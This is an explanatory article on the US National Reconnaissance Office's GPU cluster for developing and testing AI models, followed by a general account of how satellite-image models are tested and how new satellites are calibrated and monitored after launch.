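# The National Reconnaissance Office's GPU environment for testing AI models

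## What the spy satellite agency disclosed in May 2026

The Ultra Dense Environment is a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most artificial intelligence (AI) models. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US agency that designs, buys, launches and operates intelligence satellites, owns the cluster and uses it to develop and test AI models. Chris Scolese, then the NRO's director, discussed it on 6 May 2026 in a speech in Denver at the GEOINT Symposium, the annual conference of the US Geospatial Intelligence Foundation. Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, is intelligence drawn from images and other data about places on Earth.

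The prepared text of Scolese's speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (Scolese, 2026), contains one sentence about the cluster in seven pages. (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) Two trade publications that covered the speech reported a little more, and the NRO added a line in a press release that July. These sources contain nearly everything public about the environment, and they differ on what it is for.

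### Who runs the satellites and who uses them

The NRO is almost 65 years old and belongs to both the Defense Department and the US intelligence community. Its satellites produce images of the ground, pick up signals and relay communications. Other agencies choose the targets, with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) setting requirements for imagery and the National Security Agency (NSA) setting them for signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions.

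Roger Mason, who has since become the NRO's director, described the arrangement in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Roger Mason*). The NSA and the NGA give the NRO its tasking, which means they decide which satellite collects what, when and with which sensor. In Mason's words, the NRO "executes collection requirements rather than setting them". The committee noted one exception in its questions: the NRO's director can make operational decisions on space control when someone attacks or threatens US satellites.

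*Maintaining Global Vigilance*, an older NRO brochure, names the NSA and the NGA among the partners that turn the agency's data into intelligence products. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, has reported that imagery analysis is the NGA's job and that the NRO does not do it.

AI makes that line harder to draw. Scolese told the symposium that the NRO gives analysts software, built into their existing tools, that detects hundreds of kinds of objects, as well as generative AI that summarises large amounts of data. A model that marks every aircraft in an image does part of what analysts used to do by eye. The division of labour probably complicates testing too. The NRO can build such a model and measure how it runs, but many of the people who know whether its output is correct or useful work for the NGA, the NSA or a military command.

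### More satellites than people can manage

The NRO used to rely on what Mason called "a handful of exquisite, monolithic satellites". In 2024 it began launching a constellation of many smaller ones into low Earth orbit. By December 2025 the constellation had nearly 200 satellites in orbit and was the largest government satellite fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*.

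Officials usually cite more than 200 satellites in two years, but the figure is imprecise. The NRO (2025) used it in December 2025, Scolese used it the following May, and the agency repeated it in July, although the two-year period had by then shifted by seven months. Between December and July, the agency's second-in-command, William Adkins (2026), gave the same number for "the last several years" in *Vigilance Without Delay*. None of these statements gives the size of the whole fleet.

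The growth leads to two shortages of people. One is a shortage of operators, the staff who plan what the satellites do and monitor their condition. Scolese said that as the constellation grows it will exceed what human operators can effectively manage, so the NRO has to build more autonomy into its operations. He did not say that it had already reached that limit. In March, according to NRO's *Dr. Scolese speaks at AAS Goddard Space Science Symposium* (2026), he said that the NRO now delivers a whole constellation rather than a single satellite. He added that people at the agency now talk about 1,000 satellites as if that were no big deal, though he announced no plan for that many.

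The agency is also short of people to look at the data. Adkins said in April that the new constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. He did not define a collection, so the number cannot be converted into images or hours of analysts' time. The NRO (2026) reported that he told an industry audience in August, "We don't have enough humans to go through all this." This volume of data creates a need for AI, and Adkins said the 2025 collections also help the agency improve its machine learning algorithms.

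All of this comes from officials who were arguing for AI, and the NRO publishes no staffing figures to check it against. Simple arithmetic supports their argument, though, because a workforce that grew in step with the number of satellites would have had to multiply within two or three years. The agency's customers also want their data sooner. Mason told the senators that automated steps must replace manual ones and that only AI could process data at the speed and scale of the new constellation.

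### GPUs, verification and validation

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw graphics, which requires working out the colour of millions of points at once. GPUs also suit AI models, because running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many of the entries at the same time. A conventional processor does fewer calculations at once and takes much longer. A cluster joins many GPUs with fast connections so that they can share the work on one large model or run many smaller jobs side by side.

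The chips are expensive, and US intelligence agencies have had trouble getting enough of them. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times story that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. Current and former officials told the reporters that people in the White House and Congress worried that a chip shortage was making the agencies fall behind in testing and deploying AI for top-secret work. The request covers the spy agencies as a group, so it doesn't show how many chips the NRO has or will get. But officials were treating computing power as a limit on testing in the same month that Scolese spoke.

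In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. Suppose a contract requires a model to find 90% of the ships in a set of test images, and the model finds 93%. It has passed verification. But it may still fail validation if the test images all show open water in clear weather and the analysts mostly want to know about crowded harbours in haze. In that case the test was done correctly, but the requirement left out something the users cared about.

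Scolese used both words, but not always in these senses. For models that optimise satellite designs or assign tasks to satellites, he called verification straightforward and described it as running the model and confirming that it meets its requirements and delivers the expected output, which fits the definition. He then said that the NRO can "validate that AI systems function correctly and produce acceptable results", which sounds partly like verification, and that proving a solution optimal remains difficult. A collection plan can obey every rule and satisfy its users and still be worse than one that nobody has computed. Later he spoke of the need to "verify the prediction and outputs of a model", meaning checking that particular answers are correct. This differs from checking a system against its requirements, and is generally harder when nobody has an independent record of the truth.

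### What the agency uses AI for

The speech covered many uses, of which four matter most here: speeding up on-orbit checkout, the period of testing and calibration between a satellite's launch and its entry into service; tasking satellites across the constellation; using AI agents to help turn plain-language requests into instructions for NRO systems; and data fusion, which combines measurements from different sensors or sources into one estimate. Scolese also mentioned software to look for unusual behaviour in spacecraft and ground systems, search old mission documents, check design requirements for gaps and speed up contracts. Some of this is ordinary office work. Breaking Defense (2025) had reported the previous September that much of the growth in the NRO's use of AI was in the "back office", on systems similar or identical to commercial business software.

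One item on the list is the NRO's use of AI to write test procedures from requirements documents. This may save a good deal of labour, but it can also let mistakes through, because if the model misinterprets a requirement, the test it writes will contain the same error.

Scolese divided these uses by how hard it is to check the results. In the speech as delivered, he called verification "relatively easy" for satellite design, checkout after launch and tasking, since the agency can run tests to double-check the outcomes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office*. The prepared text has only design and tasking in this group. Data fusion is the hard case in both versions, but for different reasons. In the prepared text, the problem is that the answers are not always immediately verifiable and often rest on measurements that nature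 or an adversary has obscured. On stage, Scolese said that fusion is difficult to test because the agency is often doing it in real time. More time would help with the second problem, but would do little about the first if no one ever finds out what was obscured.

### Four descriptions of one cluster

Scolese brought up the Ultra Dense Environment in the speech after discussing the hard cases and explainability, the degree to which people can find out how a model reached a particular output. Breaking Defense reported his spoken remarks. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) covered the speech the following week. The agency announced his departure as director on 13 July in a press release, *The Honorable Christopher J. Scolese departs the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026).

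| Account | Description of the environment | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scolese, prepared text | "infrastructure", with GPU capacity doubling "this fiscal year" | Supporting the development of AI that customers can rely on |
| Breaking Defense, on the speech as delivered | "a series of GPUs" | Trying out models and capabilities from the NRO and its industry partners |
| Defense Daily | "a testing environment" | Testing and verifying the AI-based models that the agency uses |
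| NRO, July press release | "a one-of-a-kind research and development environment" | Developing foundational AI models at scale |

The NRO's own two descriptions of the cluster are about development, while the two reporters' descriptions are about testing. The reporters probably did not invent this. Both publications include a phrase about a series of GPUs that is missing from the script, so Scolese seems to have departed from his text and explained the cluster in his own words. The surrounding lines of the script also support the testing description. Scolese had just said that the NRO builds trust in its AI through "rigorous testing and validation", continuous monitoring and clear documentation, and he introduced the cluster as an investment to that end.

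The descriptions are compatible, since developers test a model many times while building it, but they suggest different main uses for the cluster. "Foundational" models, more often called foundation models, are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many jobs. Training one can occupy a large number of GPUs for weeks, whereas testing a finished model usually takes much less computing. If the July description is more accurate, testing may be a fairly small part of what the cluster does. The NRO also has not said that it has a separate test team, which would provide a stronger check than having developers test their own models.

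Defense Daily's opening sentence connects the environment with workflows, on-orbit checkout, satellite tasking and data fusion. That list describes where the NRO is applying AI and does not establish that the agency has run a checkout or fusion model on the cluster. Breaking Defense presented the cluster as part of the effort to understand AI better and did not tie it to any particular use.

The NRO wrote in July that Scolese had worked with industry to create the environment, and Breaking Defense reported that staff use it to try out industry's models as well as their own. It is unknown whether any company both helped build the cluster and supplied models for testing on it. Scolese also encouraged companies to help the agency figure out how to do the necessary validation and testing. This request suggests that in May 2026 the NRO had the hardware but was still working out at least some of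 the tests.

The agency also tests AI outside the cluster. In 2025 Scolese spoke of small satellites, under the name Big Impact, that test autonomous operation in space. Breaking Defense reported that the NRO launched a second set early that year, consisting of two CubeSats, each roughly the size of a large shoebox, that tested small-scale optics and AI applications in orbit. ExecutiveGov's *Povak* reports that in September 2026 the deputy director, Maj. Gen. Christopher Povak, called for more practice with new systems in joint exercises with the Air Force and Space Force. He was talking about satellite architectures in general, but such exercises are closer to validation than anything engineers can do on a cluster, because the eventual users take part.

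### What remains secret, and what has happened since

The NRO has not disclosed how many GPUs the Ultra Dense Environment contains or which type, what it cost, where it is, or who supplied it. Nor has it published the criteria that models must meet there or any test results. The agency has not explained the name, but "dense" in data centres usually refers to the amount of computing power in each rack of equipment, and it may mean that here. The NRO normally keeps such details secret, though it sometimes releases them. *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250 Million Budget*, in Defense Daily, reports that an NRO officer told a conference that the agency's new cyber protection office has more than 600 staff and a budget of $250 million a year.

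The doubling is the only quantity Scolese gave, and without a starting point it does not show how much capacity the NRO would have. "Capacity" could mean the number of chips or the amount of calculation they can do. Newer chips do more each, so the amount of calculation could double without the number of chips doubling. It is also unclear whether the doubling applied to this cluster alone or to the NRO's GPUs in general. The fiscal year in question ended on 30 September 2026, and the agency does not appear to have said since then whether it met the target.

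The agency has said very little about the environment. The NRO's (2026) news summary of the May speech covered testing, monitoring and the "black box" problem but not the cluster. Adkins did not mention it in his April speech, and the agency's account of his August remarks does not include it either. The July press release is the latest known official reference to it.

Scolese left on 10 July after almost seven years as director, and Adkins took over his duties for a few weeks. The NRO swore in Mason, previously an executive at the defence contractor V2X, as its 20th director on 17 August (NRO, 2026). In his answers to the Senate committee's questions about AI and data, Mason did not name the Ultra Dense Environment. He supported cloud computing, in which an agency draws on shared data centres as its needs rise and fall, but added that some systems or types of data may be better off on dedicated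 hardware on the agency's own premises. He also wanted academia and industry to help apply and adapt models so that the NRO could concentrate on using them in its missions. If he follows that course, more of the models the NRO has to test will come from outside the agency.

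## How AI models are tested on a GPU cluster

The NRO has not published its procedure for testing AI models, but it is probably broadly similar to the one most engineers follow. The best public evidence on where such tests go wrong comes from civilian research on satellite images, much of it from 2026.

At the start of a test campaign, engineers freeze the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that prepares its inputs, and the confidence level above which it reports a detection. If a developer changes any of these halfway through, the earlier and later scores describe different systems. The testers also write down the requirements before anyone sees a score. For a ship detector, these might state the smallest ship it has to find, the share of ships it may miss, how many false alarms it may raise per image, and the regions and weather in which these limits apply.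 If the requirements didn't specify regions and weather, a developer could meet them on an easy set of images.

### Recorded, simulated and degraded data

The model then runs on recorded data that its developers held back from training. A model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will work on new data. Developers usually hold back a random share of the data, but holding back a whole region makes a harder test. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to test models on environmental tasks, such as estimating the amount of plant matter in a forest. It holds back a random 15% of the data from outside Africa and all the data from Africa. All eight pretrained models tested had trouble generalising to a region for which they had no labelled examples. An intelligence agency faces the same problem whenever a crisis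 starts in a place it has rarely observed.

Recordings of rare events are scarce, so testers add simulated data. They can generate a thousand hazy harbours, or repeat a sensor fault that has happened only once, and they know the right answer because they built the scene. But a simulator leaves out whatever its builders did not think of, and how faithful it looks can depend on the measure used. *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) compared ship detectors trained on reference satellite products with others trained on simulated versions. For one design, average precision, which reflects both missed ships and false alarms, was 0.337 with the reference data and 0.323 with the simulated data. On a score that counted only the more confident detections, the gap was much wider, at 0.356 against 0.236.

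Mason told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would put more emphasis on digital twins, detailed software copies of physical systems, to find integration failures before anyone builds the hardware. A twin that shows whether a satellite's parts work together may still produce unrealistic images.

Testers also damage good recordings on purpose. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five strengths, to four sets of labelled images and ran 16 models on the altered images. Mean accuracy on the clean images was 84%. At the middle strength, it fell to 66% with blur, 34% with cloud and 15% with noise.

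The heaviest cloud covered almost the whole image, and no model can identify what is not visible. A model's confidence should be low in such cases, but almost all of these models became overconfident as the images got worse. Their ranking on clean images also gave almost no indication of their ranking under moderate noise, so an agency that bought the winner of a clean test could easily have bought the wrong model.

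### When test data leaks into training

Held-back data is only useful if the model has not already learned from it in some form. Engineers call such prior exposure data leakage. Satellite images are prone to it because neighbouring pixels look alike and satellites photograph the same places repeatedly.

Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, measured the effect of overlap between training and test data on a single image of the University of Pavia. The image is hyperspectral, meaning it records many narrow bands of colour. The models label each pixel as asphalt, trees, gravel and so on, using the square of 9 by 9 pixels around it. When Alkhatib picked training and test pixels at random, the squares overlapped, and 45% of the test area also lay inside training squares of the same class. The best model scored 96.2%. Choosing training and test pixels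 farther apart cut the overlap to under 2%, and the same model scored 55.2%.

Some of that drop probably has another cause, since training pixels from fewer parts of the image show the model less variety. But the best deep network's lead over a support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, also shrank, from 34 percentage points with random pixels to 4 with separated pixels. The 4-point lead is less than the variation between runs, and the three other deep networks scored slightly below the support vector machine on separated pixels.

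Testers usually try to prevent leakage by splitting the data by place and date. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) notes that a test pixel can still sit beside a training pixel at the edge of a block, so careful testers leave an empty strip between training and test blocks. Developers can also cause leakage if they adjust a model each time they see its test score, because they gradually fit it to the test even though it never trains on those images. Testers therefore keep a final set that the developers never see. Models from outside companies are harder to check, because a foundation model's training data may be too large or too secret for anyone to confirm that it excludes the test images.

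### Scoring and sorting the failures

To score the outputs, testers need ground truth, an independent record of what was there. For ships, they often use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal vessels use to broadcast their identity and position. For buildings, they can use official maps. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) scored models against Poland's national map database, which the authorities update only every three to five years, and left out places where buildings had changed in the meantime. In one image examined closely, about 30% of the errors lay within a pixel of a building's edge. Many of these were slightly misplaced outlines of buildings the model had found, which count the same as missed buildings in a raw score.

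Testers then sort the failures by condition, such as region, season, sensor, haze or object size. In the Polish tests, the score was the area that both the model and the map marked as building, divided by the area that either marked. The median score was 0.49 to 0.53 in industrial and dense urban districts but only 0.28 to 0.34 in suburbs and villages, a difference that an overall average of about 0.4 would not show.

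After this, the testers can release the model, return it to its developers or release it with restrictions. A restriction can limit where and when people use the model, or it can make the output less specific. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly released crop-mapping model built on Prithvi, a foundation model from NASA and IBM. When they merged its 13 categories into 10, accuracy rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points without retraining. Similarly, a ship detector that confuses two classes of destroyer might be good enough if it reports only "warship".

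### Why the work takes many GPUs

The number of runs grows quickly. Lehmann's 16 models, four image sets and 15 combinations of damage and strength come to 960 tests, not counting repeats. Training takes additional GPU time, and *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports an average of about 10 hours on two GPUs for each small ship detector at each operating point. Language models need repeated runs because they can give different answers to the same question. AI agents also need containment because they can act on other systems during a test. Most of these jobs do not depend on one another, so twice as many GPUs can finish them in roughly half the time.

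Still, two GPUs of a kind sold for desktop computers were enough to train those ship detectors. Small image models would not by themselves justify a large cluster, but large models, detailed simulation and the sheer volume of recordings might. Suppose a GPU needs one minute to process a collection. Replaying the more than 400,000 collections that the NRO's new constellation made in 2025 would take about nine months on one GPU and under three days on 100. (The figure of 100 is only an illustration.)

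An agency can rent this capacity or own it. In *Additional Questions for Dr. Roger Mason*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that data from the new constellations brings "exponential increases in cloud and compute costs". Mason supported the cloud but did not rule out dedicated hardware, much as he had answered the Armed Services Committee. He saw an advantage in the cloud's use of several data centres, which keeps it working if one fails. He did not say which systems or data need dedicated machines, and he added that any decision has to weigh the alternatives and their costs.

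Renting GPUs suits a test campaign before a release, which needs many of them for a few weeks. Owning them makes more sense if constant retesting would keep them busy. Secrecy also favours ownership, because the test data may include the agency's most sensitive images, and the results show the conditions in which its models fail, which would be very useful to an adversary. However, commercial companies already run classified cloud services for US intelligence agencies, so secrecy does not rule out renting. Dedicated machines let testers keep the chips and software constant, so that a change in speed or accuracy is more likely to come from the model.

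The NGA uses a cloud platform called NUDL for less sensitive material. According to an NGA brochure, people from universities, companies and partner agencies can run their own algorithms on it if they have a written agreement with the NGA. Its catalogue offers more than a million commercial optical and radar images, and the platform keeps each company's intellectual property separate. The brochure describes NUDL as a place for experiments and demonstrations. Because developers can browse these images, the NGA would need a separate, closed set for a final test.

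### Counting rare failures

Some failures matter even if they occur once in a thousand cases, and ruling them out takes many trials. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The probability of n trials without any failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

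(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

Even a good model can fail this test. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials on average is twice as reliable as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Its developers may want to fix the one case that failed and run the same test again. A clean result would then prove little, because they would have fitted the model to the test. They would need 3,000 new trials.

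The calculation also fails when the trials are correlated. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software that recognises the same ships in two satellite images. The part of the test that ran aboard the satellite CogniSAT-6 had 242 vessel data points from only three pairs of images. Ships in one image share the same light, haze and camera, so whatever causes one error is likely to cause several. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of objects in each group and r is the correlation between their results. Here m is about 81. If r were 0.1, which is only an assumption, the 242 data points would be equivalent to about 27 independent trials. Matching 3,000 independent trials would then take about 27,000 data points from more than 300 pairs of images.

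More trials do not help if they all differ from real use. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) matched ships in six satellite scenes to their AIS tracks, and every match was correct. Two of the scenes contained 62 and 41 ships. The upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% if these 103 ships were independent trials, but it is 39% if each of the six scenes counts as one trial. Every ship the software detected also had an AIS track, so the test contained no known case of a ship with its AIS transmitter off. Those are the ships an intelligence agency most wants to find, and more matches from the same kind of traffic would not show how well the software handles them.

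### New sensors, places and seasons

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight satellite-image foundation models on 11 tasks, each with familiar and unfamiliar data. On average, the models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data regardless of their size or design, but individual results varied widely.

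Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, tested the effect of a new sensor. They trained a compact model to detect clouds in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, then ran it on images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite whose pixels each cover 75 metres of ground instead of 10 to 20. Accuracy fell by 48 percentage points to just under 40%, worse than a coin toss, though the same change of satellite slightly improved the model's flood maps. Retraining the cloud detector on labelled Kanyini images raised its accuracy to 97%, so the problem was fairly easy to fix once someone had collected and labelled those images.

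They also moved the retrained model from a GPU to a copy of the satellite's own processor, which uses less precise arithmetic. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.22% to 97.10%. An emulator of the flight hardware gave the same accuracy, but its power draw peaked at 5.76 watts, compared with 7.26. A GPU cluster can probably measure the accuracy of a model meant for a satellite quite well, but engineers need something close to the real hardware to find out whether the satellite can supply enough power to run the model.

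Poor accuracy in a new region can be caused by the timing of the images. Kolluru and colleagues ran the crop model at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its output with existing crop maps, which contain errors of their own. Mean accuracy was 65% at the US sites and 40% in Europe. When they kept the sites the same but used images from dates that did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply, so timing explained much of the apparent failure in Europe. The model's reported confidence stayed high, and between 12% and 51% of each affected scene had a confident but wrong label. The researchers could detect the problem by running the model repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how uncertain the combined answer was, but this multiplies the computing needed for each image.

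A model can do badly even on images from the month it was trained for if the ground conditions differ. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* describes training a model for each month and running every model on images from 65 dates, which took 12,480 classifications. Among the May to August models and images, the overlap score stayed between 0.39 and 0.44. The December model scored 0.42 in validation but 0.17 on December images in general, because it had learned from a snow-covered scene and did badly where the snow was different or absent. A tester who sorted the failures only by month would have missed that snow was the cause.

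### Shadow running, drift and retesting

Before people rely on a new model, engineers often run it in shadow mode. It receives the same live data as the existing system, but nobody acts on its output, so its mistakes do no harm. Staff record both systems' answers and examine the cases where they differ. This tests the model on current conditions, including ones nobody thought to include in the test set.

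Shadow running misses errors that both systems make. This is a risk even when the systems have different designs. *Ten Architectures, One Error* found shared failure modes across ten kinds of model. Staff should also check a sample of the cases where the systems agree. Shadow running also can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the new model's advice. If the new model recommends pointing a satellite elsewhere, staff never get that image, so they can't learn whether it would have been useful.

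Conditions keep changing after a model is released, which engineers call drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of drift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when a camera starts producing blurred images. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes but each kind looks the same, as when a fishing season fills a harbour with small boats. In a concept shift, the same input comes to mean something else. An adversary could cause this by parking convincing decoys where real aircraft used to stand.

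Monitoring software usually compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ. It may detect the blur but may miss good decoys, because they look normal. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source monitoring tools and found trade-offs between how well they detect a shift and how quickly they respond. An alarm also does not show that the model has got worse. In a medical study, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), every method detected when images came from a different site, but this did not reliably predict whether the model's performance would drop. Similarly, the results for Kanyini's flood maps improved even though the sensor changed a great deal.

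People therefore have to keep checking some of the outputs against ground truth, and if they check only a few, they will be slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose analysts check 100 outputs a week and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. They would find an average of two errors a week instead of one, but even at the old rate they would find two or more in about one week in four by chance. They would need many weeks of checks to be confident that the rate had changed. Scolese promised continuous monitoring but did not say who at the NRO checks the outputs or how many they check.

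A model needs retesting when its weights change or when anything around it changes, including the sensor, the calibration or compression of the images, the chip it runs on and the confidence threshold for reporting a detection. It also needs retesting for use in a new region or season, unless the original tests covered it. Engineers usually rerun the old tests to see whether anything has broken and add new ones for whatever has changed. The NRO keeps adding satellites, so if it follows this practice, retesting may well take more of its computing time than first tests do.

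## Checking a new satellite after launch

Each new NRO satellite goes through on-orbit checkout before anyone relies on its data. Launch shakes the hardware and sunlight heats it unevenly, so a sensor rarely keeps the exact alignment it had in the factory. The NRO does not publish its checkout plans, but civilian agencies do. One well-documented example is NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO).

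### From first contact to service

Engineers check power and communications first, because they can't repair a satellite that has no electricity or doesn't receive commands. *Instrument Commissioning timeline for NASA-ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar (NISAR)* (Sharma, Doubleday and Shaffer, 2018) describes a 90-day plan. The plan starts once the satellite has opened its solar panels, faces Earth, generates more power than it uses, and sends and receives signals. Engineers then spend five days switching on the basic systems, about five unfolding the radar antenna, and six testing GPS and data links and starting to raise the orbit.

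Checking the two radars takes 66 of the 90 days. Engineers switch them on in stages, run a self-test, and compare its output bit by bit with the results from before launch. Next, the satellite rocks slightly for a day while its radar collects data, and engineers compare the antenna's measured direction with the expected one. The first correction removes most of the misalignment, and they repeat the measurement every three to four weeks.

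Most of the other calibrations need particular places on the ground. Rainforest in the Amazon and Congo basins is good for testing brightness because its radar echo hardly changes over time, and metal reflectors at surveyed positions are good for testing location. Engineers also run both radars together and send trial collections through the ground stations and processing software to test those too. They hand over to routine service once all the parts meet their specifications and the staff and procedures are ready.

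These plans often slip. Sharma and colleagues noted that Europe's Sentinel-1A radar satellite, also scheduled for 90 days, needed about two and a half months more to finish its calibration. NISAR launched on 30 July 2025 and, according to NASA, began raising its orbit on 26 August, although the 2018 plan scheduled this for about the eleventh day. ISRO announced the start of the science phase in *NISAR Mission enters Science Phase*, dated 28 November 2025, but NASA puts it in early January 2026, just over five months after launch.

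Scolese said that AI speeds up checkout at the NRO "by more quickly identifying calibration patterns", and that this work gives later missions a repeatable foundation. He gave no figure for the time saved. A calibration pattern might be a pointing error that grows as the sun warms one side of the satellite. Software could find this error in a few days of data, before an engineer notices it on a chart.

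The NISAR plan suggests a limit to how much time AI can save. Its main calibrations had to wait for the satellite to reach its final orbit, on about day 35, and then for passes over ground targets on a 12-day cycle. Faster analysis does not shorten either wait. AI probably helps more with a constellation of similar satellites, because calibrating the first few gives good starting values for the rest, and because the same small group of engineers may have to check dozens of satellites at once.

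### Calibrating with known points on the ground

If a satellite camera 500 kilometres up points one hundredth of a degree off target, everything in its images appears about 87 metres from its true position. To measure the error, engineers choose sharp features with surveyed positions, such as road junctions. Software finds each feature in an image and records how far it appears from its surveyed position. Blur and imperfect matching add some random error to each measurement, so the engineers average many of them.

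If single measurements scatter by s metres and there are n independent points, the standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from the right answer, is

standard error = s / √n

Halving the standard error takes four times as many points. With a scatter of 10 metres, the standard error is 2 metres for 25 points (10/√25) and 1 metre for 100 points (10/√100).

The formula fails if the points share an error. Suppose the satellite's estimate of its position is typically 3 metres off during any one pass. This shifts all the points in the image together, so 100 points give a standard error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 metres, and 1,000 points would only reduce it to about 3 metres. Engineers therefore use images from several passes, because an automated calibration based on a single pass could greatly understate the error.

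Engineers then test the correction on points they didn't use to estimate it. Mapmakers call the points used for fitting "control points" and the ones held back "checkpoints". Suppose engineers fit the correction to 25 control points and then measure 30 checkpoints. The average error at the checkpoints should be close to zero, but the control points introduce an uncertainty of 2 metres and the checkpoints about 1.8 metres. The combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1.8²), or about 2.7 metres. An average error above about 5.4 metres, twice the combined uncertainty, would suggest a faulty correction. If the errors grow towards one edge of the image, the camera has probably rotated as well as shifted.

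The current standard of the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) also requires at least 30 checkpoints, up from 20, according to a summary by the US Geological Survey. The surveyed positions of these checkpoints contain errors too. ASPRS used to require checkpoints to be three times as accurate as the finished map, but it dropped the rule because maps are now accurate to a few centimetres and surveys three times as accurate would cost too much (ASPRS, 2024). Mapmakers must now include the survey error in the accuracy they report.

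Scolese could call it "relatively easy" to verify AI for checkout, as Breaking Defense reported, because surveyors measured the checkpoints' positions before launch, the test takes a few passes, and anyone can repeat it. Engineers can run an AI model and a conventional method on the same images and see which is more accurate at the checkpoints, without needing to know how the model found its correction.

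The test is weaker where there are no checkpoints. The open ocean has no road junctions, so an agency looking for ships has to assume that a correction measured over land still holds at sea. The agency also has to keep testing the satellite. In *Landsat 8–9 Geometric and Radiometric Calibration and Characterization* (2026), the USGS describes continual monitoring and adjustment of two satellites already in service. NASA plans to keep collecting NISAR calibration data over the sites used in the mission's first 90 days.

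### Finding faults in telemetry

Scolese also said that the NRO uses AI to find "subtle deviations from normal spacecraft behavior that human operators might miss". The AI looks for them in telemetry, the measurements a satellite sends down about its condition. Each temperature, voltage or status signal is a channel, and one satellite can have thousands. Most control centres already have software that raises an alarm when a reading leaves a fixed range.

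Fixed ranges miss faults that depend on context. A battery at 20°C may be normal in sunlight but suspicious after half an hour in the Earth's shadow. A model can learn such relationships from past telemetry, usually without any examples of faults. One kind of model predicts the next readings from the previous ones. Another compresses a stretch of telemetry into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, which works well only for patterns like those in its training data. In both cases, engineers choose how large a gap between the model's output and the real readings triggers an alarm.

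Precision and recall measure how well this works:

precision = true alarms / all alarms

recall = faults found / all faults

Suppose a satellite has 10 faults and the software raises 16 alarms, of which 8 each find a different fault. Precision is 8/16, or 0.5, and recall is 8/10, or 0.8. A lower alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

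F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The example scores 0.54. With the two values swapped, it would score 0.71.

Precision matters because the software makes so many checks. If 200 satellites have 1,000 channels each and software checks every channel once an hour, it makes 4.8 million checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 48 false alarms a day. If each takes an engineer an hour to dismiss, six engineers would spend their whole working day on false alarms.

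Real faults are much rarer. Two European satellites in a public data set each had between eight and nine anomalies a year, based on timelines that the researchers altered for secrecy. At that rate, 200 satellites would have about five a day. Even if the software found all of them, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Engineers tend to stop taking alarms seriously when most of them are false.

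Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a rate of 1 in 4.8 million checks. By the rule for rare failures, about three days of fleet telemetry without a false alarm would demonstrate that rate if the checks were independent. However, hourly readings from one channel resemble each other, and a single disturbance can affect many channels, so the checks are not independent. Software can reduce the number of alarms by combining those that are close in time or come from related channels, but this may hide a second fault.

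### Benchmarks from real spacecraft

The largest public test of such software comes from the European Space Agency (ESA). Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, worked with ESA's spacecraft engineers to label more than 1.5 billion readings from two missions. The team searched all of the telemetry again because the incident reports gave only approximate times, listed only a few of the affected channels, and often left out familiar faults. They dropped a third mission because its anomalies were few and too easy to find.

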